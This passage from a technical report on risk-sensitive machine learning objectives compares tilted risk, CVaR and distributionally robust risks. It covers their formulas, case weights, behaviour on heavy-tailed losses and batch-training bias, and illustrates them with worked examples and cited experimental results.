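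Yıldırım and colleagues also had to cut the learning rate for positive tilts, from 0.01 to 0.0001 in the regression problem and from 0.001 to 0.0002 for plain gradient descent in the classification problem. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* reports the same instability on images of handwritten digits, using a loss that also allowed for small changes to the images. Without the logarithm, training diverged in the first epoch at a learning rate of 0.001, while the capped approximation ran at 0.01. The exponential of the loss can also become too large for the computer to store. In single precision, this happens at a loss of 0.89 when γ = 100.

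### Tilting between groups

Often the developer worries about a group of people, devices or classes that does badly, and not about single cases. The hierarchical version of tilted training applies the formula twice. It first computes a tilted risk R_g within each group g, with its own tilt τ, and then combines the groups:

J = (1/γ) log( Σ over groups of (share of cases in g) × exp(γR_g) )

If τ equals γ, this is the ordinary tilted risk of the whole sample. As τ goes to zero, R_g approaches the group's average loss, and only the differences between groups matter.

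Because J includes each group's share of the data, a small group gets less weight than a larger group with the same risk. With one rare case for every 20 common ones, the rare class gets half of the total weight only when its risk exceeds the common class's by log(20)/γ. This gap is 30 at γ = 0.1 and 0.06 at γ = 50. Li and colleagues used γ = 50 between classes at this ratio.

### What positive tilts achieved

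Li and colleagues tested positive tilts on several tasks where average performance hides poor results for one group. One task was federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. On vehicle data from 23 sensors, the standard method reached an average accuracy of 0.853 but only 0.421 on the worst tenth of devices. A tilt of γ = 0.1 between devices raised accuracy on the worst tenth to 0.707 and left the average unchanged. An earlier method built for this purpose did about as well, scoring 0.704 on the worst tenth.

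In meta-learning, a model learns a starting point from which it can adapt quickly to new tasks. With 5,000 sine-wave fitting tasks, the standard method had an average error of 1.23 and an error of 5.16 on the worst tenth of tasks. A tilt of γ = 2 lowered these to 1.14 and 4.29. The tilted method's maximum error was 13.59, compared with 14.31 for a method that minimises the maximum directly. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of optimising a maximum over so many tasks.

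They also compressed credit records with principal component analysis, which summarises data in a few dimensions and usually loses more information about some groups than others. At γ = 200 the losses for people with high and low education were almost identical, and at γ = 10 the gap narrowed less. The useful values of γ in these experiments range from 0.1 to 200, a factor of 2,000. Such a wide range is expected because γ has units, so knowing a good γ for one loss helps little in choosing γ for another. Li and colleagues chose γ by trying a list of values on validation data.

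The results on class imbalance are less clear. The table shows test accuracy from Li and colleagues on HIV-1, a biological dataset with about four common cases for each rare one.

| Method | Rare class | Common class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.822 | 0.966 | 0.934 |
| CVaR | 0.844 | 0.964 | 0.937 |
| Tilted, γ = 0.1 | 0.840 | 0.964 | 0.937 |
| Tilted, γ = 50 | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.924 |
| ERM with decision threshold 0.26 | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.917 |

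The large tilt made the classifier almost equally accurate on the two classes but lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point. ERM did nearly as well once Li and colleagues adjusted the probability threshold at which the classifier switches its answer. They see avoiding this adjustment as an advantage of tilting, though the developer still has to tune γ.

The differences were larger when the rare class was reduced to one case in 21. Accuracy on that class was 0.503 with ERM, 0.621 with CVaR and 0.836 with the hierarchical tilt, which also had the highest overall accuracy of the three. The comparison favours the tilt because it used class labels to form its groups, while CVaR used only individual losses. Focal loss, a common remedy that gives hard cases more weight without using groups, reached 0.806.

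## Distributionally robust risks, the worst average over nearby distributions

Model B has a lower average loss than model A only if fewer than about 1.27% of cases are severe. The developer believes the share is 1%, but that figure comes from a sample, and future cases may differ from past ones. A distributionally robust risk (DRO risk) accounts for this by scoring a model by its average loss on the worst distribution within a set distance of the data distribution.

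It can be described as a game. The developer picks a model, and an imaginary adversary then gives each case a weight w. The model's score is the reweighted average loss, E[wL]. Weights can't be negative and must average 1, so that they still describe a probability distribution. With no further rule, the adversary would put all the weight on the worst case and the score would be the maximum loss. A budget a therefore limits how far the weights can stray from 1:

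DRO risk = max over w of E[wL], subject to w ≥ 0, E[w] = 1 and E[f(w)] ≤ a

Here f is convex with f(1) = 0, so E[f(w)] is zero when every weight is 1. Statisticians call E[f(w)] an *f-divergence*. Each choice of f gives a different risk.

To take a gradient step in training, the developer computes every loss, finds the adversary's worst-case weights, and uses them to average the gradients.

### The χ² risk

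The easiest version to solve by hand uses f(w) = (w − 1)²/2, the χ² divergence. Let m be the mean loss. Since the weights average 1,

E[wL] = m + E[(w − 1)(L − m)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most the square root of E[(w − 1)²] times the standard deviation of L. The budget keeps E[(w − 1)²] at or below 2a, so the score can't exceed

m + √(2a × variance)

The adversary reaches this limit by making w − 1 proportional to L − m:

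w = 1 + √(2a/variance) × (L − m)

For model B, the mean is 0.895 and the variance is 15.4. At a = 0.02 the risk is 0.895 + √(0.04 × 15.4) ≈ 1.68. Severe cases get a weight of 2.99 and ordinary cases 0.98, as if the share of severe cases had risen from 1% to 2.99%. Model A scores 1 at any radius. B falls behind it at a = 0.00036, the budget that lets the adversary raise the severe share to 1.27%. The radius enters through a square root, which is why such a small one matters. (Some papers leave out the factor of ½ in the divergence, and their radius is then twice as large for the same set.)

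The formula holds only if no weight comes out negative. For B, it holds up to a = 49.5, where all the weight is on the severe cases and the score is 40. It can fail at a much smaller a when the long tail is on the low-loss side. A model that loses 40 on 99% of cases and 0.5 on the other 1% has the same variance as B and a mean of 39.6. At a = 0.02 the formula gives 40.4, which is more than the largest possible loss. The correct value is 40, because the adversary cannot reduce the weight of the low-loss cases below zero.

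### The Cressie–Read family

Holland defines DRO risk with a family of divergences that has one parameter, c:

f(w) = (w^c − cw + c − 1) / (c(c − 1))

Setting c = 2 gives the χ² divergence, and letting c approach 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, E[w log w]. For c above 1, the search over all the weights reduces to a search over one number θ:

DRO risk = min over θ of { θ + (1 + c(c − 1)a)^(1/c) × (E[(L − θ)₊^k])^(1/k) }, where k = c/(c − 1)

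This resembles the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR, but raises the excess over θ to a power. Because of the outer root, it isn't an optimised certainty equivalent, and a random batch no longer gives an unbiased gradient.

The worst-case weights are proportional to (L − θ)₊^(1/(c − 1)). Above θ, they grow linearly with the excess L − θ when c = 2, with its square when c = 1.5, and with its square root when c = 3. At a fixed radius, a smaller c allows more extreme weights.

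Duchi and Namkoong (2018) point out in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that only losses above θ count, and conclude that guarding against a changed distribution is equivalent to controlling the tail. But θ can be far from the tail. For B with c = 2 and a = 0.02, the best θ is −18.8, which is below every loss, so every case counts.

### CVaR and tilted risk as robust risks

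CVaR is the largest reweighted average loss when no weight may exceed 1/(1−β). It therefore limits each weight instead of the total divergence, which corresponds to an f-divergence whose f is zero for weights up to 1/(1−β) and infinite above that.

This adversary can choose the distribution of any subpopulation that makes up at least 1−β of the data. As Duchi and Namkoong explain, CVaR is therefore the average loss of the worst such subpopulation, even if nobody has identified it. If a model's CVaR at β = 0.95 is 8.4, no group that makes up 5% or more of cases can have an average loss above 8.4. In the Cressie–Read family, CVaR is the limit as c goes to infinity, if the radius grows with c to keep the factor in front at 1/(1−β).

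The KL divergence leads to tilted risk. Suppose first that the adversary has no fixed budget but pays a price of 1/γ per unit of divergence, and so maximises

E[wL] − E[w log w]/γ

The best weights are exp(γL)/E[exp(γL)], exactly the case weights of tilted risk. Substituting them into the expression leaves R(γ), the tilted risk itself. With a fixed budget, the price has to be such that the adversary spends exactly a, and the risk becomes

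KL risk = min over γ > 0 of { R(γ) + a/γ }

Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, call this the entropic value-at-risk. Earlier work had already shown that the worst distribution is an exponential tilt. *Measuring Model Risk* (2013) finds the tilt for a small ball by solving an equation in the radius, and notes that actuaries call such distributions Esscher transforms.

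For B at a = 0.02, the equation gives γ = 0.033. The tilted risk there is 1.30 and a/γ adds 0.61, for a KL risk of 1.91. Training at this point would use the same case weights as tilted risk with γ = 0.033, although the score is higher. In ordinary tilted training γ is fixed, but here it depends on the model and changes as the losses change. If the developer measures losses in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, γ falls by a factor of 1,000 and the ranking of the models stays the same, so a radius avoids the problem with units that a fixed tilt has.

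The same radius means different things for different divergences:

| Limit on the adversary | Weight of a severe case | Weight of an ordinary case | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ², a = 0.02 | 2.99 | 0.98 | 1.68 |
| KL, a = 0.02 | 3.57 | 0.97 | 1.91 |
| χ², a = 1 | 15.1 | 0.86 | 6.45 |
| KL, a = 1 | 35.7 | 0.65 | 14.6 |
| No weight above 20 (CVaR, β = 0.95) | 20 | 0.81 | 8.4 |

Once the budget a reaches log(100), or about 4.6, the KL adversary can put all the weight on B's severe cases, whereas the χ² adversary needs a budget of 49.5. The KL risk is finite only if E[exp(γL)] is finite for some γ above zero. The χ² risk needs only a finite variance, so it is finite for some heavy-tailed losses whose KL risk is infinite.

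### What a small radius penalises

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study how fast the worst-case average rises as the radius grows from zero. For smooth divergences, the rate is proportional to the standard deviation. To a first approximation, every member of the Cressie–Read family adds √(2a × variance) to the expected loss, so c matters little when a is tiny. For B, the approximation is already poor at a = 0.02, where it gives 1.68 but the KL risk is 1.91.

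Other sets penalise other kinds of spread. Under total variation, which adds up the absolute changes in probability, the adversary moves a little probability from the smallest loss to the largest, so the increase in expected loss depends only on the gap between them. A cap just above 1 gives CVaR with β near zero, which raises the score in proportion to the mean minus the smallest loss. For B that difference is 0.395. CVaR at this level mainly drops the smallest losses, so the distribution of the large losses affects it only through the mean. Mixing the mean with CVaR at a high β instead penalises spread on the large-loss side. Gotoh and colleagues warn that reducing one of these measures of spread can increase another, so a decision that is robust by one measure may be more fragile than the ordinary solution by another.

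### Wasserstein balls, which move the cases

All of these adversaries can only reweight cases that already have some probability, so a failure with zero probability in the data stays at zero. (Some divergences can be defined to allow new cases, but the DRO literature usually rules them out.) Ganguly and Křetínský illustrate the limitation with a disaster that has zero probability under the assumed model. When they raised its loss from 50 to 1,000, the KL risk didn't change, while a risk based on a Wasserstein ball rose by 807.5.

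The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least total movement, probability times distance, that turns one into the other. Instead of counting a photograph three times, a Wasserstein adversary can alter its pixels, and larger changes use up more of the budget. If the loss is convex and cases can lie anywhere in the space, the risk has a simple form, which Kuhn and colleagues derive:

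1-Wasserstein risk = mean + a × (steepest slope of the loss as the case changes)

The adversary approaches this value by moving a smaller and smaller share of the cases further and further. The ∞-Wasserstein ball prevents this because it lets every case move by at most a. The worst risk over this ball is the average, over all cases, of the worst loss within distance a of each case. Adversarial training of neural networks minimises the same quantity.

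The loss distribution alone isn't enough to calculate either number, because both also depend on how B's loss would change if the cases were slightly different. Two models with the same steepest slope get the same addition under the 1-Wasserstein formula, even if one has a much heavier tail. Gotoh and colleagues find a similar problem when a retailer chooses how much stock to order. The steepest slope is the same for every order size within the range of past demand, so the robust order equals the ordinary one over a wide range of radii. They suggest that a 1-Wasserstein ball may be a poor choice for this decision.

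Still, reweighting the recorded cases gives little protection if the cases themselves are wrong. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, chose portfolios of ten assets using 300 months of past returns. One method reweighted the months under CVaR's cap, and another let individual returns fall anywhere within set intervals. On the original data, the reweighting method came close to the best trade-off between return and the chance of a loss, while the interval method was more conservative. After random changes of up to 2% to every return, the reweighting method did substantially worse and the interval method was almost unaffected. This was a single random trial, though Bertsimas et al. describe the result as typical.

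### Two reasons to use the same formula

A developer might minimise the χ² risk because the share of severe cases could drift above 1%. Economists call this attitude ambiguity aversion. Another might minimise it out of risk aversion, certain that the share is exactly 1% but considering a loss of 40 much worse than 80 losses of 0.5. In the Ellsberg paradox, a thought experiment that Kuhn and colleagues cite, people can bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on one with an unknown mix. Many choose the known urn even though the odds on the other could be just as good or better. Because the possible loss is the same in both bets, their choice shows ambiguity aversion.

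The two developers can use identical training code, but they should choose the radius differently. For the first, a is a guess about the world. At a = 0.02, B's average loss will be at most 1.68 as long as the severe share stays at or below 2.99% and the losses themselves don't change. Beyond that there is no guarantee. For the second developer, a expresses a preference, and no amount of data could show it to be wrong. (A third use is to allow for sampling error in the mean. The radius then shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the sample grows.)

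They should also test the result differently. The second developer can look at the tail of the losses on new cases from the same distribution. The first needs data from a changed distribution, and Duchi and Namkoong caution that DRO won't necessarily beat ERM when the change isn't the worst one. In one simulation, they trained linear classifiers on 100 cases, with a = 0.5 and c set to 1.5, 2 or 4, and tested them on data whose true classification rule differed more and more from the original. With no change, ERM had the lowest average loss. Under large changes, the order reversed and c = 1.5, the most cautious setting, did best.

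To choose c and a without future data, they sort the training cases by the value to be predicted, split them into five equal groups and hold out a fifth of each group. They then keep the setting with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. This works only to the extent that differences within the current data resemble future changes.

The worst-case distribution also depends on the model, because it adds weight where that model's losses are highest. Real changes, such as a hospital starting to admit older patients, are unlikely to add weight in such a closely matching pattern. A ball large enough to include the resulting distributions may therefore make the robust risk too conservative. Group DRO narrows the set of distributions by reweighting only known groups.

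### Training on large datasets

The weights depend on every loss in the training set, so an exact gradient step requires a full pass through the data. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon, Duchi and Sidford showed in 2020 how to avoid this for CVaR and the χ² risk. Their main method finds the worst weights within each random batch and uses them to take a gradient step.

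The batch score is too low on average, as it is for tilted risk. In the formula with θ, each batch gets its own best θ, and an average of separate minima can't exceed the minimum of the average. For model B and batches of 64, the average batch score compares with the true one as follows:

| Risk | True score | Average batch score |
|---|---|---|
| χ², a = 0.02 | 1.68 | 1.42 |
| CVaR, β = 0.95 | 8.4 | 8.35 |
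| CVaR, β = 0.99 | 40 | 19.2 |

The bias of a batch estimate of CVaR depends on how many cases are in the worst 1−β of the batch. A batch of 64 has 3.2 such cases at β = 0.95 but only 0.64 at β = 0.99. Levy and colleagues prove that the bias for a batch of n cases is at most of order 1/√((1−β)n) times the range of the loss. For the χ² risk, the bound is the range times √((1 + a) log n / n). This bound shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, if the risk uses a penalty proportional to the χ² divergence instead of a limit on it.

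If the losses are convex and the batch is large enough, the number of single-case gradients needed to come within ε of the best score doesn't depend on the size of the training set or the number of parameters. For CVaR, the number is of order 1/((1−β)ε²), and a matching lower bound shows that no method of this kind can do much better. For the χ² budget, it is of order a/ε³, while the best known lower bound was of order a/ε². Reaching these rates in general takes a second method, which combines batches of random sizes so that their biases nearly cancel. In the experiments, this method was slower than ordinary batches.

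They trained linear classifiers on features from existing neural networks. One dataset mixed 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones, and the other was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To come within 2% of the best training score, the full-data method needed 9 to 16 times as much computation as the batch method on the digits and 27 to 36 times as much on ImageNet. With a χ² penalty, ImageNet training took 380 minutes on the full data and 16.5 minutes in batches of 5,000. Even with batches of around 50, the bias was usually small, far below the worst-case bounds.

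The performance gains were smaller. On the digits, DRO cut the loss of the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM, with little increase in average loss. On ImageNet's ten worst classes, the loss fell by 5% to 10% and accuracy rose by about four percentage points. However, average loss rose by up to 10% and average accuracy fell by about one point.

In *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) argue that most earlier distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) methods still suit neural networks badly. Those methods often use plain gradient steps, while deep learning relies on adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which set a separate step size for each parameter. Many also need the full loss of a group before they can reweight it. Computing the exact worst-case weights from the start can also be a mistake,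 since a high loss early in training may only mean that the model hasn't learned that case yet.

Their optimiser, ALSO, learns the weights gradually:

1. Draw an ordinary random batch and compute its losses.
2. Multiply each case's gradient by the current weight of its group, and update the model with Adam.
3. Raise the weights of groups with high losses in the batch, and pull all the weights part of the way back towards a starting distribution.
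4. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.

A group can be a class, a data source or a single case. Feoktistov and colleagues prove convergence for smooth non-convex losses, and report better results than ERM and earlier DRO methods on tasks that include unbalanced classes and adversarial attacks. Their objective scales each group's loss by the group's size, so if two groups have the same average loss, the larger one gets more weight unless the developer changes the starting distribution. The objective also penalizes KL divergence with weight λ and, in its basic form, sets no limit on the divergence. It is then a tilted risk across groups with γ = 1/λ, and the developer has to retune λ whenever the scale of the loss changes.

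## In what sense these risks weight the tail at least as heavily as the mean

Holland claims that CVaR, tilted risk and DRO risk are all at least as sensitive as the mean to large losses. We can test this by looking at the value of the risk, the case weights, the effect of spreading losses further apart, and how heavy a tail can get before the risk becomes infinite. The claim holds for the value and for spreading losses. It holds for case weights only if the tail is treated as a group.

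### The risk is never below the mean

CVaR and tilted risk with γ above zero are optimised certainty equivalents, so they have the form min over θ of θ + E[φ(L − θ)]. The function φ is convex, passes through the origin and has slope 1 there. (CVaR's φ has a kink at the origin, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1/(1−β), but the line with slope 1 still touches it from below.) A convex function never drops below such a line, so φ(x) ≥ x for every x. Therefore

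θ + E[φ(L − θ)] ≥ θ + E[L − θ] = E[L]

This is true for every θ, including the best one.

Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, split φ(x) into x plus an excess that is never negative. The risk is then the mean loss plus the average excess, minimized over θ. For CVaR, the excess is β/(1−β) times the distance from θ for losses above θ, and the distance itself for losses below. For model B at β = 0.95, the best θ is 0.5 and the severe cases lie 39.5 above it, so the average excess is 0.01 × 19 × 39.5 ≈ 7.5. Adding the mean, 0.895, gives the CVaR of 8.4.

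DRO risk is never smaller than the expected loss. The data distribution is at distance zero from itself, so it always belongs to the set of distributions over which DRO risk takes the maximum. The largest average loss over that set can't be smaller than the average under one of its members. This holds for Wasserstein balls as well as for reweighting.

Both proofs are special cases of a general result about coherent risks. Artzner and colleagues wrote their 1999 axioms for finance, and Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Tailoring to the Tails*, restate them for losses:

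- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- Subadditivity: the risk of the sum of two losses is at most the sum of their risks.
- Monotonicity: if one model never loses more than another on any case, its risk isn't higher.
- Translation equivariance: adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk.

A *coherent* risk satisfies all of them. A risk is *law-invariant* if it depends only on the loss distribution and not on which cases have which losses. CVaR and the reweighting versions of DRO risk are both coherent and law-invariant. Tilted risk is law-invariant but fails homogeneity, as we saw when we changed the units from thousands of dollars to dollars. A Wasserstein risk isn't law-invariant, because it also depends on how the loss changes between neighbouring cases.

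Monotonicity needs stating because the mean plus the variance fails it. A model whose loss is always 4 has a risk of 4 by this measure. A model whose loss is 4 on half the cases and 0 on the rest has a risk of 2 + 4 = 6, although its loss is never higher than the first model's.

Cherny and Madan (2006), in *Coherent Measurement of Factor Risks*, call the mean the "most liberal" risk in this class. Every law-invariant coherent risk is at least as high as the mean, and none is higher than the maximum loss. The lower bound has a simple proof when all cases are equally likely. Suppose that 99 of 100 cases lose 0.5 and one loses 40, as under model B. We can move every loss to the next case, with the last one going to the first, and repeat this until we have 100 arrangements.

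1. All the arrangements have the same loss distribution, so by law invariance they have the same risk.
2. Each case suffers the severe loss in exactly one arrangement, so the average of the 100 arrangements is a loss of 0.895 on every case.
3. By subadditivity and homogeneity, the risk of this average is at most the average of the 100 risks, which is B's risk.
4. The risk of a certain loss of 0.895 is 0.895, so B's risk is at least 0.895.

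The third step only needs convexity, which means that the risk of an average is no higher than the average of the risks. Tilted risk isn't coherent, but it is convex, so the proof still covers it. *On Prudence of Risk Measures* (Gao, Leung and Xanthos, 2026) uses the general version: for any convex, law-invariant risk that meets a mild continuity condition, replacing a random loss by its mean never raises the risk.

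### The tail as a whole gets at least its share of the weight

Case weights show how a risk reacts when a loss gets worse, which the risk's value alone does not. If every loss in a group of cases with total probability p rises by a small amount δ, the mean rises by pδ and the risk rises by pδ times the group's average weight.

Under CVaR, tilted risk and the reweighting versions of DRO risk, the weights average 1 and never fall as the loss rises, so the cases above any threshold have an average weight of at least 1. If their average were less than 1, at least one of them would have a weight below 1. The cases below the threshold have smaller losses, so their weights would be below 1 too, and the overall average couldn't be 1.

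A group above the threshold stays above it as its losses grow, so the result also holds for large changes. If every loss above the threshold rises by the same amount, these risks rise at least as much as the mean. When B's severe loss rises from 40 to 60, the mean increases by 0.2, tilted risk at γ = 0.01 by 0.33, the χ² risk at a = 0.02 by 0.60, and CVaR at β = 0.99 by 20.

The same isn't true of individual cases. Take the version of B that loses 0.5 on 95% of cases, 10 on 4% and 40 on 1%. Its mean is 1.275, so a loss of 10 is nearly eight times the average. The case weights are:

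| Risk | Loss of 0.5 | Loss of 10 | Loss of 40 | Average weight of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| χ², a = 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.40 | 2.80 | 1.68 |
| Tilted, γ = 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 33.0 | 7.9 |
| Tilted, γ = 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 100 | 20 |
| CVaR, β = 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| CVaR, β = 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

The last column is above 1 for every risk except the mean. But CVaR at β = 0.99 gives no weight to the losses of 10, and tilted risk at γ = 1 gives them a weight of less than a billionth.

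The risks differ in how large a loss must be to gain weight. For CVaR the threshold is the β-quantile, apart from ties, and for tilted risk it is the value of the tilted risk. Under the χ² risk, every loss above the mean gains weight as long as no weight has reached zero. A small χ² radius is therefore closest to how a reader might understand Holland's sentence, although it adds little weight to any one case.

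Cherny and Madan criticise CVaR for giving two models the same score whenever their worst cases match, even if one is clearly better on the rest. They prefer the expected worst loss among several independent draws. With 100 draws, the weights in the example are 0.006 for the ordinary cases, 9 for a loss of 10 and 63 for a loss of 40. The highest possible weight is 100, as with CVaR at β = 0.99, but CVaR at that level gives the moderate failures no weight.

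When the simple formula for a 1-Wasserstein ball applies, the risk is the mean loss plus the penalty on the steepest slope. Unlike the risks above, it gives every case a weight of 1, so it meets the condition on weights only because it treats the recorded losses exactly as the mean does.

### Spreading losses apart never lowers the risk

In economics, a *mean-preserving spread* makes some losses larger and others smaller, so that the distribution spreads out but its mean stays the same. A risk that stresses the tail should rise under such a change, or at least not fall.

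In *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints*, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) define one loss distribution as a spread of another if the two have equal means and, for every β, the area under the first's quantile curve from β to 1 is at least as large as the area under the second's. Dividing that area by 1−β gives CVaR at level β, so by definition a spread keeps the mean the same and doesn't lower CVaR at any level.

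Equivalently, a spread never lowers E[g(L)] for any convex function g, and this condition covers the other risks. For each fixed θ, φ(L − θ) is convex in L, so a spread can't lower θ + E[φ(L − θ)] or its minimum over θ. The same argument applies to the Cressie–Read formula, because (L − θ)₊ raised to a power k above 1 is also convex. Blier-Wong and Lauzier note that law-invariant coherent risks and law-invariant convex risks all respect spreads under standard regularity conditions. *Jensen gaps and the decomposition principle* (2026) calls this property convex-order consistency.

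The result about the mean is a special case of this one, since any loss distribution is a spread of a constant loss equal to its mean.

Replacing the losses within a group by their average reverses a spread. *On the extension property of dilatation monotone risk measures* (2020) proves that this never raises the risk for a broad class of risk measures that includes the convex law-invariant risks discussed here. If a hospital system logs the average loss per ward instead of the loss per patient, a CVaR computed from its log can therefore be too low but never too high.

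A spread never lowers these risks, but it can leave one unchanged. The earlier variation on B, with losses of 391 on a tenth of the worst 1% and 1 on the rest of that 1%, is a spread of the original. It raises the χ² risk at a = 0.02 from 1.68 to 3.36 and CVaR at β = 0.999 from 40 to 391, but leaves CVaR at β = 0.99 unchanged.

VaR can fall when losses become more spread out around the same mean. Suppose a model loses 10 on 6% of cases and nothing otherwise. Its mean loss is 0.6, and its VaR at β = 0.95 is 10. If it instead loses 15 on 4% of cases, the mean is unchanged, but VaR drops to 0 because the failures now lie beyond the 95% quantile. CVaR at the same level rises from 10 to 12. A developer who trained on VaR would therefore have a reason to make failures more severe if that also made them rarer.

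Financial regulation has created this incentive, at least in theory. Blier-Wong and Lauzier cite a result by Bernard and Tian that an insurer under a VaR limit does best to reinsure its moderate losses and leave the largest ones uninsured. They also cite Weber's finding that a firm under the European Solvency II rules can shrink its VaR requirement almost to zero by splitting into enough subsidiaries. Replacing the VaR limit with a CVaR limit at the same level removes the reward for pushing losses further into the tail.

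### How heavy a tail each risk can take

If losses have no upper limit, as with cross-entropy, a risk can be infinite. CVaR is finite whenever the mean is. Tilted risk is finite only if E[exp(γL)] is finite at the chosen γ, and the χ² risk is finite only if the second moment, E[L²], is finite. These conditions matter only for the upper tail. The differences appear in the three standard distributions below, where the lognormal is the exponential of a standard normal variable.

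| Loss distribution | Mean | CVaR, β = 0.99 | χ², a = 0.02 | KL, a = 0.02 | Tilted, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 5.6 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| Lognormal | 1.65 | 15.2 | 2.08 | infinite | infinite |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 3 | 64.6 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The Pareto loss is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5). Its 0.99-quantile is 0.01^(−2/3) ≈ 21.5, and the average loss beyond any level x is 3x, so CVaR is about 64.6. CVaR is by far the largest of these risks for the exponential loss, and it and the mean are the only ones that are finite for the Pareto loss.

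CVaR stays finite because it caps each weight. At β = 0.99 no weight exceeds 100, so CVaR can't exceed 100 times the mean if losses are never negative. The χ² adversary has no such cap. Suppose it adds an amount m to the weight of every loss above x. Ignoring small corrections, this uses up m²x^(−1.5)/2 of the budget, so the adversary can afford m = √(2a) × x^0.75. The extra average loss is m times the probability of exceeding x, times the average loss there:

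√(2a) × x^0.75 × x^(−1.5) × 3x = 3√(2a) × x^0.25

The extra loss grows without limit as x increases. A smaller radius makes it start lower but doesn't stop the growth. At a = 0.02, the extra loss is 6 when x is 10,000 and 60 when x is 100 million.

If the data distribution has a tail heavier than exponential, the KL risk is infinite however small the radius. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, show that every KL ball around such a distribution contains distributions with an infinite mean. Some alternative distribution has an infinite mean and a finite divergence from the data distribution. Mixing a small enough share of it into the data distribution produces a mixture that lies inside the ball and still has an infinite mean.

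Within the Cressie–Read family, the developer can choose c to set how heavy the loss's tail can be before the risk becomes infinite. The risk is finite if the moment of order k = c/(c − 1) is finite. For the Pareto loss, this requires k below 1.5, or c above 3, so the risk is finite at c = 4 but not at the χ² setting, c = 2. Kruse and colleagues warn that these divergences can also be too strict. Around a lognormal distribution, the ball excludes every power-law tail, including ones that a limited sample could hardly rule out. KL is too loose there, since the worst case is infinite. Kruse and colleagues propose a family of divergences between the two.

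Tilted risk with a fixed γ is stricter than the KL risk in that it can be infinite when the KL risk is finite. For the exponential loss in the table, tilted risk equals −log(1 − γ)/γ, which is 1.39 at γ = 0.5 and infinite for γ ≥ 1. The KL risk of this loss is finite at every radius because the radius determines γ and keeps it below 1.

Every training sample gives a finite score, since its largest loss is finite, but the largest losses dominate that score. Among a million draws from the Pareto distribution, the largest is typically around 10,000. Tilted risk at γ = 0.1 lies within 138 of that loss, and it will keep rising as the sample grows.

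A developer can also combine the two ideas and take the worst CVaR over a ball of distributions. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) studies how this worst CVaR behaves as β approaches 1. If the data distribution has a power-law tail, the worst CVaR over a χ² or similar ball grows at least as fast as the ordinary CVaR raised to some power above 1. With lighter tails, it is higher by at least a constant factor. If the ball is a Wasserstein ball and the tail is light, the worst CVaR grows faster than any power of the ordinary one. In each case the ball contains distributions with heavier tails than the data distribution. Deo proposes excluding them by defining the ball with a divergence that grows faster than any power, and centring the ball on a distribution whose tail is extrapolated from the more common large losses.

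### The price of a rare event

Checking whether the risks are finite distinguishes them only when losses are unbounded. Fröhlich and Williamson also compare them on a bounded loss from a single event. The *fundamental function* of a risk is its value for a loss that is 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise. It is t for the mean and min(1, t/(1−β)) for CVaR, because CVaR weights the event by 1/(1−β) until the event fills the whole tail.

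Their χ² variant uses the divergence function (w − 1)² for weights above 1 and 0 for weights below 1, and limits the total divergence to 1. If the adversary gives an event of probability t a weight w above 1, the divergence is t(w − 1)², so w can be at most 1 + 1/√t. This weight raises the event's probability from t to t + √t, and the fundamental function is min(1, t + √t). Because the divergence function has no factor of ½, the limit of 1 corresponds to a = 0.5 in this report's units, which Fröhlich and Williamson consider extreme for practical use. They treat KL in the same way.

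| Risk | t = 0.01 | t = 10⁻⁶ | Multiple of the mean at t = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| CVaR, β = 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.00002 | 20 |
| CVaR, β = 0.99 | 1 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| χ² variant | 0.11 | 0.001001 | 1,001 |
| KL variant | 0.377 | 0.0955 | about 95,500 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

For an event that happens once in a hundred cases, CVaR at β = 0.99 is already at its maximum and far above the χ² variant, but for a one-in-a-million event, the χ² variant is ten times CVaR. The extreme budget isn't the main reason, since at a = 0.02 the χ² variant is still 0.000201, twice CVaR.

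For the χ² variant the multiple of the mean is 1 + 1/√t, which grows without limit as the event gets rarer. CVaR's multiple can't exceed its cap on the weights, for this or any other loss that is never negative:

mean ≤ CVaR ≤ mean/(1−β)

Fröhlich and Williamson therefore class CVaR as equivalent to the mean, meaning that each is at most a constant times the other. The χ² risk is equivalent in this sense to √E[L²], the root mean square of the loss. Neither the χ² risk nor the KL risk is equivalent to the mean, because no constant multiple of the mean bounds them. Even for CVaR, a factor of 100 is enough to reverse most choices between models, as it did for A and B. If losses can be negative, CVaR is no longer bounded by a constant times the mean either. For example, a model that gains 1 or loses 1 with equal probability has a mean loss of 0 and, at β = 0.99, a CVaR of 1.

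For a coherent law-invariant risk, the fundamental function determines the risk of any loss with two possible values. Model B always loses 0.5, and loses another 39.5 with probability 0.01, so its risk is 0.5 plus 39.5 times the fundamental function at 0.01. For the χ² variant, this is 0.5 + 39.5 × 0.11 ≈ 4.8.

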